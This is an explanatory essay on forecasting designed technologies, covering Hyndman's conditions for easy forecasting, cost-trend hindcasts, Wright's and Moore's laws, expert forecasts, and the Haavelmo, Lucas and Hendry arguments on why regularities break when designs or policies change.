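# Forecasting engineered systems when designers change what is predicted

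## What makes something predictable, and how do designed systems differ?

Forecasting means estimating the future value of a quantity from what people know today. Engineers, investors and governments forecast the price of solar panels, the speed of computer chips, software failures and the scores of artificial intelligence (AI) models. People build all of these technologies and can change them after a forecast is published, sometimes because of the forecast. Astronomers who predict eclipses don't have this problem, because people can't change the Moon's orbit.

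In a 2021 podcast summarised in SAS's *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting*, Rob Hyndman, a statistician at Monash University, defined a forecast more strictly as an estimate of the probability distribution of a variable that someone will observe in the future. This distribution is written P(y(T+h) | I(T)), where y is the quantity, T the date of the forecast, h the number of steps ahead and I(T) the information available on that date. A single-figure forecast is usually the mean or median of this distribution. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, often 95%.

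Most forecasts of technology rest on a regularity, a pattern in past data that the forecaster assumes will continue. If the cost of a component has fallen by 20% a year, for example, the forecast for h years ahead is today's cost times 0.8^h. Its accuracy depends on pattern stability, the degree to which the regularity still holds in the forecast period. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, after which the old fitted pattern no longer holds. A temporary disturbance, such as a shortage that raises the cost for one year, is called a shock. If a structural break shrinks the yearly fall to 5% just after the forecast, the real cost five years later is (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4, times the predicted one, and that ratio keeps growing.

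Prediction intervals give little protection here, because statisticians usually calculate them as if the fitted model were correct. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) checked intervals from two standard families of statistical model on real data from two forecasting competitions. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the outcomes contained as few as 76.8%, and never more than 95%. They think the biggest reason is probably that the calculation leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong.

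A forecast also differs from a target, which is a value that people work to reach. For businesses, OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* distinguishes between a forecast, which is as accurate a prediction as possible, a goal, which is what someone would like to happen, and a plan, which is the set of actions meant to make the two match. In practice, companies confuse forecasts with goals. Makridakis and colleagues mention firms that pay bonuses to salespeople who exceed their own forecasts, which gives the salespeople a reason to forecast low. Forecasts and goals are even easier to confuse with engineered systems, because the people who announce a system's performance for next year are often the people who will build it.

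### Five conditions for an easy forecast

In the same podcast Hyndman listed what makes a quantity easy to forecast:

1. Forecasters understand the factors that make it vary.
2. They have a lot of data.
3. The future is similar to the past.
4. The forecast cannot affect the outcome.
5. There is relatively little natural or unexplained variation.

These conditions are matters of degree, and one can sometimes substitute for another. SAS gives the example of dice, where anyone who knows how a fair die works can write down the probabilities without data on past throws. But no amount of understanding lets them predict the next throw, so the last condition sets a minimum error that the others can't reduce.

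Plenty of data isn't enough either. An earlier version of the list, in Hyndman's blog post *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?*, had only three conditions: understanding, data and the absence of feedback. Exchange rates have plenty of data but don't meet the other two conditions, and Hyndman puts the chance of correctly predicting whether a rate will rise or fall tomorrow at about 50%.

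Electricity demand over the next few days comes close to meeting all five. Temperature drives most of it, through heating and air conditioning, and demand tends to be lowest on mild days of around 20 °C. Holidays and the state of the economy have smaller effects. Utilities hold long records of both demand and weather. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Forecasting* (2024), a reader's notes on Hyndman's textbook, sets out two ways of using them. An explanatory model writes demand as a function of outside causes:

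d = F(temperature, population, time of day, day of week, error)

A time series model uses only the history of demand itself:

d(t+1) = F(d(t), d(t−1), d(t−2), …, error)

Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. The explanatory approach requires a temperature forecast first. This is a small problem for electricity, because weather services forecast temperature well a few days ahead.

The similarity condition holds too, since people cool their homes on hot afternoons this summer much as they did last summer. Feedback is weak because a grid operator who expects a peak schedules more power stations, which changes the supply, while households go on using their air conditioners as before. Unexplained variation depends on how many households the forecaster adds together, since one family's decision to do the laundry at midnight barely changes a city's total. According to Monash University's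 *Forecasting*, which describes Hyndman's work on smart meters, the predictors that work for a whole network also work for a single home, but with much larger percentage errors.

A new product is much harder to forecast. In April 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said that there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning any significant market share. Makridakis and colleagues open their review with that remark and call the iPhone possibly the most successful product ever marketed. Apple had not yet sold an iPhone, so Ballmer had no sales data and could only guess at what would drive demand. The only history available was that of other phones, which would resemble the next decade only if buyers treated the iPhone as another phone.

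Forecasters can partly make up for a new product's lack of sales history. Amazon predicts a product's sales by training neural networks on the sales histories of related products, which helps when the new product is of a familiar kind, such as a kettle. With a new kind of device, someone must first decide which products count as related, and the forecast depends mostly on that decision. Forecasters can also fit an innovation diffusion model, a curve for how adoption spreads. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2022) include such models in their survey of the field in *Forecasting*. But a few months of early sales can fit curves with very different final market sizes. Before a product has any sales, judgement is the only option, as Makridakis and colleagues note.

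Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. A maker who expects weak sales can advertise more, cut the price or cancel the product, and each of these affects sales.

### When the pattern itself moves

The future is never exactly like the past, but forecasters don't need it to be. Hyndman argues in Hyndsight that a good model captures how things are changing, so only the manner of change has to stay the same. Sales that have always fluctuated may go on fluctuating, and a cost that has fallen by a fifth each year follows a regular pattern even though it is always changing. Forecasts become less accurate when the rate or form of change shifts.

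Makridakis and colleagues think the sophisticated forecasting models of earlier decades rested on two faulty assumptions, that patterns stay constant and that the model with the best fit to past data will also forecast best. In early competitions, simple smoothing methods, which average past values with more weight on recent ones, beat far more elaborate statistical models. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this partly to simple methods suffering less when the process behind the data changes. It's unclear from the competitions how much of the result this explains, because elaborate models also overfit. They fit noise in the old data as if it were pattern, which would produce the same ranking even if the process never changed. In later competitions, elaborate models overtook smoothing with the help of better procedures for choosing among them.

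Their account of a 2010 competition on tourism demand isolates the effect better. The organisers compared forecasts from past tourist numbers alone with forecasts from models that also used prices and similar causes. They ran those models twice, once with predicted values of the causes and once with the true values, filled in afterwards. Forecasts from past numbers alone were the most accurate. More surprisingly, the models did worse with the true values than with the predicted ones. If the relation between prices and tourist numbers had held steady, using the actual prices should have helped. The authors infer that the relation changed during the study. Their rule for both electricity and tourism is that causes improve a forecast only when someone can predict them accurately and their relation to the outcome is likely to last.

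They also give three reasons why forecasts of social quantities are unlikely ever to match those of astronomy or meteorology. First, there is little theory about the underlying mechanisms. Second, much of the abundant data measures something other than the quantity of interest. Economists have daily share prices, for example, but no daily record of household spending. Third, people react to forecasts. A central bank that forecasts high house prices may raise interest rates, which would bring prices down. Engineered systems have features of both the physical and the social cases. Engineers often understand the mechanism of a chip far better than economists understand that of a housing market, but deciding which chip to build next is a social process.

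### Simon on artefacts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic account of this mixed character in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), which uses "artificial" neutrally to mean made by people. An aeroplane obeys natural law as strictly as a stone does, but natural law alone doesn't explain its form; one must also know that people wanted to fly. When people's aims change, the things they make change too. Artificial phenomena therefore seem contingent, while natural phenomena seem necessary. Simon thought the hard problem was how anyone can make empirical claims about systems that "might be quite other than they are."

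He starts by distinguishing three things: an artefact's purpose, its inner environment (what it is made of and how its parts fit together) and its outer environment (the surroundings in which it works). The same sundial tells time well in Phoenix, less well in Boston and not at all in the Arctic winter. A ship's clock must keep time on a rolling deck, so it needs delicate features that a mantelpiece clock doesn't. Its makers insulated the mechanism so that the hands would keep the same relation to the true time despite the ship's motion. This is a small example of invariance, which means that a relation keeps holding while other parts of the system change.

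This split makes it possible to predict a system's behaviour with little knowledge of its insides. An economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often say how it will change its prices after a new sales tax. The prediction works as long as the firm adapts well to its surroundings. When a system reaches the limits of its adaptation, its behaviour starts to reveal its inner environment. A bridge in normal service is a level surface for vehicles, and we learn almost nothing about its materials by watching traffic cross it. We can learn much more about them when the bridge is overloaded.

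A forecaster of artefacts can look for steadiness in the purposes people pursue or in the physical limits they face. But purposes shift, and a limit that belongs to one material may vanish when a designer chooses another. Simon thought artefacts could be studied scientifically, but he didn't expect theory to replace observation. His example is time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. Designers had only fragments of theory about how such a system would handle its users' competing demands, and Simon recalls that most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate." Designers learned by building the systems, watching them and rebuilding them in stages.

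### Four changes that spoil a forecast

A small formula helps to keep apart the things that people can alter. Let p(i) be how often a system meets condition i in use, and q(i) how well it performs in that condition. Its average performance is

Y = Σ p(i) · q(i)

Designers can change q, and users can change p. If people react to a forecast, p or q depends on the forecast. Whoever keeps the records can also switch from measuring Y to measuring something else.

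The time-sharing computers are an example of designers altering the mechanism. Once engineers rebuild a machine, response times recorded on the old version may not apply to the new one. This breaks the condition that the future resembles the past. It also weakens two other conditions, because only data collected since the rebuild are usable and the old understanding of causes may not carry over. Some forecasts are unaffected by such changes. Simon points out that a device for counting to a thousand can be a notched wheel or a row of ten electrical switches. Replacing one with the other does not affect a prediction that the counter will show 500 after 500 pulses, but it does affect a prediction of when the counter will wear out.

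Designers who respond to a forecast break the condition that a forecast must not affect its outcome. SAS describes a forecast of low demand that leads a company to change its sales and marketing, after which demand rises and the forecast looks poor. Similarly, engineers may fit a larger fan because a forecast predicted overheating. The mechanism may be stable and the forecaster may have understood it well, but the error came from treating the designers' next decision as fixed. Readers can't distinguish this from bad forecasting by looking only at the outcomes, because those don't show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

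Users can also change what is predicted, even in electricity, the model case of easy forecasting. A household that installs rooftop solar panels draws less from the grid on a hot, bright afternoon than it did at the same temperature the year before. This changes the relation between temperature and grid demand, even though the network's engineers have changed nothing. The *Electricity Demand Forecasting Methodology Information Paper* (2019) from AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity markets, therefore treats rooftop solar, battery storage, electric vehicles and appliance uptake as separate things to forecast. As with a redesign, the future no longer resembles the past, but here the old measurements of the parts remain valid and only need new weights. For example, a computer that fails on 1% of short jobs and 10% of long ones will fail on 1.9% of all jobs if nine-tenths are short,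 and on 5.5% if half are.

Replacing the measure doesn't change the system or its users, but it interrupts the supply of data. Forecasting methods are themselves engineered, and the competitions that rank them have changed how they measure error. The first used the average percentage error. A later one used a modified percentage error, and the fourth combined that with a scaled error, which divides a method's errors by those of a naive forecast on past data. When Makridakis and colleagues scored eight methods on the first competition's data, a simple smoothing method that adjusts for the seasons ranked second by percentage error and sixth by scaled error, on identical forecasts. A chart of the best method's score across the competitions would therefore show jumps that didn't come from better forecasting, and each new measure starts with only one data point. Makridakis and colleagues restored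 the comparison by rerunning the methods on all the old data and scoring each on all three measures, which they could do because the old series and working versions of the methods were still available.

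## How well have past trends forecast the future of technologies?

Technology trends, like the methods in the forecasting competitions, can be tested with hindcasts, which forecast a past period using only the data available before it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They took six years of costs for a technology, extended the trend as far as the record allowed and compared the result with the actual costs. They repeated this, moving the starting date forward by a year each time, and produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

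Most of the records are short, often with only 15 or 20 yearly points. A record that short covers at most about two separate ten-year periods, too few to show how far a ten-year forecast is likely to miss. Farmer and Lafond therefore worked out how errors should grow with the length of the forecast if every technology followed the same kind of random process, and checked the result against all 53 technologies together.

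### How errors grow with time

A cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year makes a straight line when someone plots its logarithm. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, so that a change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%. The traditional method fits a line:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here μ is the yearly change and e(t) is the amount by which year t departs from the line. Each departure belongs to one year only. If a shortage raises the cost this year, the model expects it back on the line next year. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

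y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In the random walk, each year's cost is the previous year's cost plus the drift μ and a random shock n(t). A shortage that raises the cost by 20% therefore leaves all later costs 20% higher unless another shock offsets it, whereas in the fitted line its effect would fade.

Fitting a trend line and using a random walk can produce different forecasts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted lines to solar electricity costs up to 2009, when material prices had pushed costs above the trend. Their forecast for 2010 drops sharply because it returns straight to the line. A random walk would have started from the 2009 cost. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short periods.

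To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and adds τ times this estimate, written μ̂, to today's value. The error has two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The first part comes from a wrong drift, repeated every year. The rest is the sum of shocks that nobody could have foreseen. If the shocks are independent and each has variance K², the average of m of them has variance K²/m, and multiplying by τ turns this into K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks add K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

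Var(error) = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30, and 20 of the 30 comes from uncertainty about the drift. With 20 past changes, the bracket would be 15. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, uncertainty about the drift adds more to the error than future shocks do. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, so a ten-year error of one standard deviation is a factor of 2.3 with five past changes and 1.7 with 33.

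The formula needs two corrections before it fits real data. First, the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 2 for m = 5. Second, the shocks are autocorrelated, meaning that an unusually good year tends to precede another good year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. The shocks then cancel out less often, so errors grow faster. The predicted squared errors were only about half the observed ones with θ = 0, but matched them at nearly every horizon with θ = 0.63, which raises the 30 in the example above to about 51.

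That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors. When they estimated θ from each record separately and averaged the estimates, they got about 0.25. They concede that a single θ for all technologies is probably wrong. The higher figure may also reflect other kinds of error, such as slow changes in the drift.

### What pooling adds

The error formula can be used to compare very different technologies. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in logarithms with a K of 0.24, while both figures for milk are 0.02. In general, costs that fall faster also fall more erratically. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by the growth in error expected at that horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors all follow one known distribution, regardless of technology or horizon, so many short records can be pooled into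 one large test of the model. The pooled records also show how wide the interval around the forecast for solar modules should be, though the central forecast still comes from the solar record.

The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent, since many use overlapping years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets with the same number of technologies and the same record lengths, and put them through the same procedure. The simulated errors often differed from the predicted distribution by chance at least as much as the real errors did.

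The most direct evidence that trends are stable comes from varying m, the number of years of past data used for each forecast. Errors fell as m grew from 4 to 16 years, roughly as they should if each technology kept its own steady drift. If trends kept changing, older data would have made the forecasts worse, and short windows would have beaten long ones. Some records contain structural breaks, but according to Farmer and Lafond these are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. More than 11 years ahead, real progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few records are long enough to test this.

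### Solar modules, coal and nuclear power

Prices in energy have followed very different trends. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 on, it fell by about 10% a year. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no clear trend. Electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive over the period Farmer and Lafond plot.

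The coal case also shows how one part of a system can limit the whole. In the analysis Farmer and Lafond cite, fuel made up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. Engineers can build cheaper power stations, but the price of coal still limits how far the total cost can fall. Doubling a plant's efficiency would only halve its fuel bill, while the cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years.

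Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar module prices from 2013 to 2030. By their figures, the median price in 2030 would be about 15 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 cents to a little over $1.10. They gave modules about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013.

Later evidence supports the direction and suggests that the rate was, if anything, too slow. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found an average yearly fall of 0.121 in logarithms over a 41-year series, compared with 0.10 in the earlier paper. Quartz reported in 2021 that solar prices had risen slightly after years of falling, because polysilicon, the raw material of most cells, had become much more expensive. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), recent studies have found many projections for solar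 power and batteries too pessimistic.

The 2013 forecast's interval is so wide that only an extreme price would fall outside it. If modules got cheaper at twice the historical rate every year until 2030, they would cost just under 3 cents a watt, which is still inside the interval. That width is justified, because 33 yearly changes provide little evidence. A planner choosing between solar and another source learns mainly that module prices are likely to fall a lot and unlikely to rise.

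### Why a trend can outlast the designs

Engineers have redesigned all these products many times, yet many of the trends continued, partly because the records follow a function. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if its unit, such as one transistor or one kilowatt-hour, kept the same function throughout. They point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades. The series continues through such changes, just as Simon's counter still counts to a thousand after someone replaces the wheel with switches.

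Averaging also smooths the series. Suppose 25 manufacturers follow the same trend, and each one's costs vary around it by 20% a year, independently of the others. The industry average then varies by only 20%/√25, or 4%, and one firm's failed redesign has little effect on it.

Selecting among designs can produce a steady trend even when the average redesign achieves nothing. If a manufacturer tries five redesigns a year, each equally likely to raise or lower the cost by 10%, and keeps one that lowers it, the recorded cost will fall by 10% in about 97% of years. The failed redesigns never reach the market, so they don't appear in the price series. This explains how a technology can be redesigned repeatedly and still follow a steady trend, but the hindcasts don't test the explanation because they use only the resulting prices.

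Trends should be weaker where designers have fewer trials to choose from. Manufacturers can try many solar modules and discard the bad ones, but nuclear plants are large projects and few are built. Builders must also adopt some redesigns regardless of cost. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised the costs of coal and nuclear power.

Other work supports the link with the type of design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a component is and how much it needs to be customised for each customer. Analysts then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. Sievert and colleagues checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. They found that 83–100% of the projected cost ranges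 overlapped with the real costs.

### Time or cumulative production?

A trend in time treats progress as something that comes with the calendar. Researchers call it a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, which chipmakers also used as a target. The main alternative goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. In logarithms, with x(t) for cumulative production,

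y(t) = y(0) + ωx(t)

Lafond and colleagues estimate ω, the exponent relating price to cumulative production, at −0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the price by 2^−0.38, or about 0.77, a fall of 23%.

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as good. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors in the hindcasts that the team left it out of the final ranking. Because the records were short, its extra parameter mostly fitted noise. Lafond and colleagues later compared Wright's and Moore's laws, both treated as random walks, on 51 technologies. They used the true figures for future production in Wright's law, which no real forecaster has, and it still forecast only slightly better than Moore's law.

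This is because, as Devendra Sahal observed in 1979, the two laws are equivalent when cumulative production grows at a constant rate r. In that case x(t) rises in a straight line with time, and μ = ωr. For solar modules r was 0.318 a year, so cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. With ω = −0.38, this gives μ = −0.121, the yearly fall in the price series. Uneven production would make the laws easier to tell apart, but adding up all past output smooths out most of the unevenness. Lafond and colleagues calculate that when production grows by 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as that of production.

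The laws give different forecasts once someone decides to change production. If a subsidy brings about one extra doubling of solar capacity by a given date, Wright's law predicts a further 23% fall in cost and Moore's law predicts none. Wright's law therefore gives a conditional forecast, which predicts what happens if a stated event or decision occurs. But cheaper products also sell more, so it's unclear how much of the fall production causes. Lafond and colleagues stress that only the correlation is well established. Hindcasts can't settle this if production grew smoothly throughout. The answer matters because analysts now use such forecasts to plan energy systems. Way and colleagues (2022) used probabilistic cost forecasts to compare three scenarios and concluded that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

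Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which can matter more than the law itself. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) reports that battery packs get 28% cheaper with each doubling and that production has grown by 60% a year. It projects that the price will fall from roughly $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to $27 in 2050, which would take four more doublings. If production kept growing by 60% a year until 2050, there would be almost 18 doublings and the price would be about 30 cents, which is absurd for a product made of metals. The forecast therefore depends mostly on when growth slows, which can't be inferred from the close fit to past data.

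When a technology is redesigned, forecasters must also decide which past production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studies machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that projections can differ a great deal even with the same learning rate, depending on whether experience with one variant or region is assumed to lower costs in others. Suppose the world has built 16 units of an old design and one of a new design, and then builds 16 more of the new one. If all units count, the total has not quite doubled, and at a learning rate of 20% per doubling, the predicted cost falls by just under 20%. If only units of the new design count, the total has doubled about four times, and the predicted cost falls by about 60%.

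### Trends against expert forecasts

The usual alternative to extrapolation is expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for forecasts, often as a range of costs with probabilities attached. Specialists can know about a laboratory result or a planned factory that is not yet reflected in price data. But *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) says that retrospective reviews often find experts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside the ranges they gave. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

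*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Jing Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested expert and statistical forecasts for the same technologies against real costs in 2019. The statistical forecasts started from several past dates and used four methods based on Moore's or Wright's law. For six energy technologies, the statistical ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The medians from the models were also closer to the real cost for five of the six, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the work by the research centre CMCC.

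In five of the six cases, real costs also fell further than both approaches' median forecasts. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so the six results are not independent tests. The longest forecast covered only ten years. The comparison is good evidence that the experts' ranges were too narrow, but much weaker evidence that trends would forecast better than experts in another field or decade.

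Expert forecasts and trend extrapolation can fail together, as they did for wind power. In *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues collected forecasts from 163 wind specialists in 2015, who in their median scenario expected costs to fall by 24–30% by 2030. A later brief from Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, compared these forecasts with costs in 2019 and 2020. Costs had already fallen below even the low figures to which the experts had given a 10% chance. The brief also estimates that onshore wind costs had fallen by 35–46% per doubling over the previous five years, two to four times the long-term rate, so extrapolating the long-term trend in 2015 would also have been too pessimistic.

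*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that in a 2020 repeat of the survey, specialists' forecasts of costs in 2050 were 50% lower than in 2015. The specialists had revised their forecasts after seeing five years of new prices, as a trend model would.

Battery forecasts were even further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put the battery price at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts are cautious because they fear ridicule if they predict a fall of 80% in ten years, even though solar power has had one. Fear of ridicule may be part of the reason, but it wouldn't explain why nuclear forecasts were too optimistic for so long.

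A trend can also stop, even if forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency among the things that could stop costs from falling. Specialists may see such a limit before it shows in prices. Trends can speed up too. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space follows Wright's law closely, but that the rate of progress increased around 2010. Its central forecast, a fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, assumes that launches keep growing at the rate seen since then. Using only recent data avoids mixing two rates of progress, but it leaves 15 years of evidence for a forecast of about the same length. When the two lengths are equal, uncertainty about the drift is as large as the uncertainty from future shocks.

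### Which technologies have a record?

The hindcasts cover technologies that succeeded well enough for someone to collect their prices. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar. They based this selection on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Lafond and colleagues, who use almost the same data, say the sample is likely to be strongly biased because it comes from examples in the learning-curve literature.

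Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis with random halves of the 53 technologies and got similar results. This shows that a few unusual cases aren't responsible for the findings, but it can't account for products that failed after three years and left no data series. Leaving out such products doesn't necessarily make the error estimates too small. The cost of refined sugar, which Nagy and colleagues kept in their sample, was among the easiest to forecast because it hardly changed. However, a sample that omits failed products can't be used to estimate the probability that a new technology will get cheaper at all.

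The sample also consists mostly of chemicals. Farmer and Lafond put 39 of the 53 technologies in that category, which includes metals. A tonne of ammonia is the same product every year, whichever plant makes it, so its price measures progress only in how it is made. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that price is a poor measure for television sets, which also improved greatly in quality. A forecaster could predict a television's price correctly and miss most of what had changed about it.

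Some measures of performance have long data series. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors in processors from 1970 to 2014. All the data from 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals. The forecast succeeded for a measure other than cost, but it covered only four years and concerned an ability that chips already had.

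New abilities are harder to forecast because a machine does something for the first time only once, so there are no past yearly changes from which to estimate a drift or a K. People ask for such forecasts about AI systems as well as rockets. The trend in launch costs can help estimate the cost of sending up the parts of a space hotel in 2040. To forecast when the first guests will arrive, someone must also judge whether cheap launches are enough to make the hotel possible, which cannot be tested with data on past launch costs.

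## Why does a regularity fail when the design behind it changes?

Cost trends have often continued through redesigns because cost per watt or per transistor describes what a product does, whatever is inside it. Other regularities depend on one particular design. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this with a car. Someone drives it repeatedly on a flat, dry road and records the top speed at each accelerator position. This may produce a formula accurate enough for driving at any chosen speed. But the formula doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes.

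A simplified car needs only two equations. Suppose the engine pushes it forward with a force a·s, where s is the position of the accelerator, and the air holds it back with a force b·v², where v is the speed. At top speed the two forces are equal, so

v = √(a·s/b)

The road tests reveal only this combined formula. If a mechanic fits an engine that pushes twice as hard at each accelerator position, a doubles and the car goes 41% faster than the formula predicts. The equation for air resistance still holds, because the force of the air at a given speed doesn't depend on the engine.

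Haavelmo called invariance "autonomy" and treated it as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures that a system might realistically have, with more important structures given more weight. For example, if engineers are considering ten equally likely changes to the car and seven of them affect its engine or shape, the speed formula still holds after only three. The equation for air resistance still holds after all except the changes of shape. A relation derived by combining others is never more autonomous than the ones it came from, and is usually less so.

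A good record of prediction doesn't prove a relation is invariant. The speed formula could hold for 20 years in a car that nobody modifies. Haavelmo distinguished this persistence, which depends on the changes that happened, from autonomy, which also covers changes that might have happened. Hindcasts measure persistence. For 53 technologies, they tested cost trends against the redesigns engineers made at the time, but not against any future redesigns.

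A formula based on past data can also leave out a cause that matters because it never varied in that data. Every speed test took place on a flat road, so the formula doesn't include slope. It fails on a steep hill, even though nobody has changed the car. Haavelmo thought economists often met this problem. They found that simple formulas, with fewer variables than theory required, fitted the data well but then failed on new data.

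Causes that always change together are just as misleading. Suppose laptop makers increase battery capacity by 10% a year and also cut power consumption by 10% a year. Running time then grows by a factor of 1.1/0.9, or about 22%, a year. A formula fitted to capacity alone would predict 22% more running time from a 10% larger battery, but putting that battery in an existing laptop gives only 10% more. The formula predicts well while both trends continue, but it can't be used to judge the effect of changing only one of them.

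### Lucas on coefficients that depend on the rule

Haavelmo's mechanic changes one part and leaves the rest alone. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), described a harder case, in which people respond to one change by making others. He was criticising the models that governments used to compare economic policies. These had the general form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

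where y is the state of the economy, x the policy (a tax rate, for example), ε a random shock and θ the coefficients fitted to past data. Analysts compared policies by putting different values of x into the formula and keeping θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of firms and households, who plan for the policies they expect. If the government sets x by a rule with settings λ, the coefficients are themselves a function of the rule, θ(λ), and a new rule changes them.

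His clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Let q be the chance that a credit that is off this year will be on next year, and p the chance that one that is on will stay on. In Lucas's simple model of an industry, the extra equipment that firms want when the credit comes on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ the fraction of the equipment that wears out each year. Firms that expect a permanent credit have no reason to hurry, while those that expect to lose it bring purchases forward. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. The expression is then 0.29 for a credit that almost never comes but is permanent once it does (q = 0, p = 1). For one that is off for five years on average and then on for a single year (q = 0.2, p = 0), it is 1.31, about 4.5 times as large. In the extreme case of a credit that constantly switches on and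 off, the ratio is about 7. A well-known study by Hall and Jorgenson had implicitly treated every tax change as permanent, so Lucas thought it could have understated the effect of a temporary credit several times over.

In engineering, the coefficients depend on the design, θ(d), and many reflect choices designers made to suit the other parts. Suppose a laptop has a 50 watt-hour battery, draws 10 watts and runs for 5 hours. At the same power, a 75 watt-hour battery would last 7.5 hours. But the designers may have kept the screen dim only because the battery was small. If they brighten it when they fit the larger battery, and the laptop then draws 12.5 watts, it will run for 6 hours. The 7.5-hour forecast used the right physics but was based on the old screen brightness. Scaling laws, formulas that relate an AI model's error to its size, data or computing power, may likewise depend on the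 training method.

Lucas concluded that analysts can still forecast how people will respond if the government announces a new rule and people understand it, as in the tax example, but not if policy changes without any announced pattern. Similarly, an engineer who knows how past designers set screen brightness for each battery size can forecast the next laptop's running time better than one who has only a table of capacities and hours.

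### Hendry on level shifts

Models of the economy do break down from time to time, but the econometrician David Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argued that Lucas had not identified the main cause. By his account, forecasts fail systematically because the average level of a variable shifts unexpectedly, whatever the reason for the shift. The argument is easiest to follow if a relation is written around its averages:

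y = μ + β(x − m)

Here m is the average of x, μ is the average of y, and β is the slope, the change in y for each unit of x. If the true values change to μ* and β* and the forecaster keeps using the old ones, the error is

error = (μ* − μ) + (β* − β)(x − m) + noise

The shift in level, μ* − μ, adds the same amount to every forecast error. The change in slope adds a positive amount when x is on one side of its average and a negative amount when it is on the other, so its effects cancel out over time as long as x keeps the same average. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) explain in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a shift in level biases every forecast until someone re-estimates the average, while a change in slope only increases the spread of the errors.

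Hendry's full analysis divides the forecast error into eight parts. Besides the two kinds of change, the sources of error include omitting variables, estimating coefficients badly and starting from inaccurate recent data. Most of the parts average to zero if the model fitted the past well. Inaccurate recent data can also bias forecasts, but statisticians often correct the figures later. Shifts in level are therefore the main source of repeated errors in the same direction.

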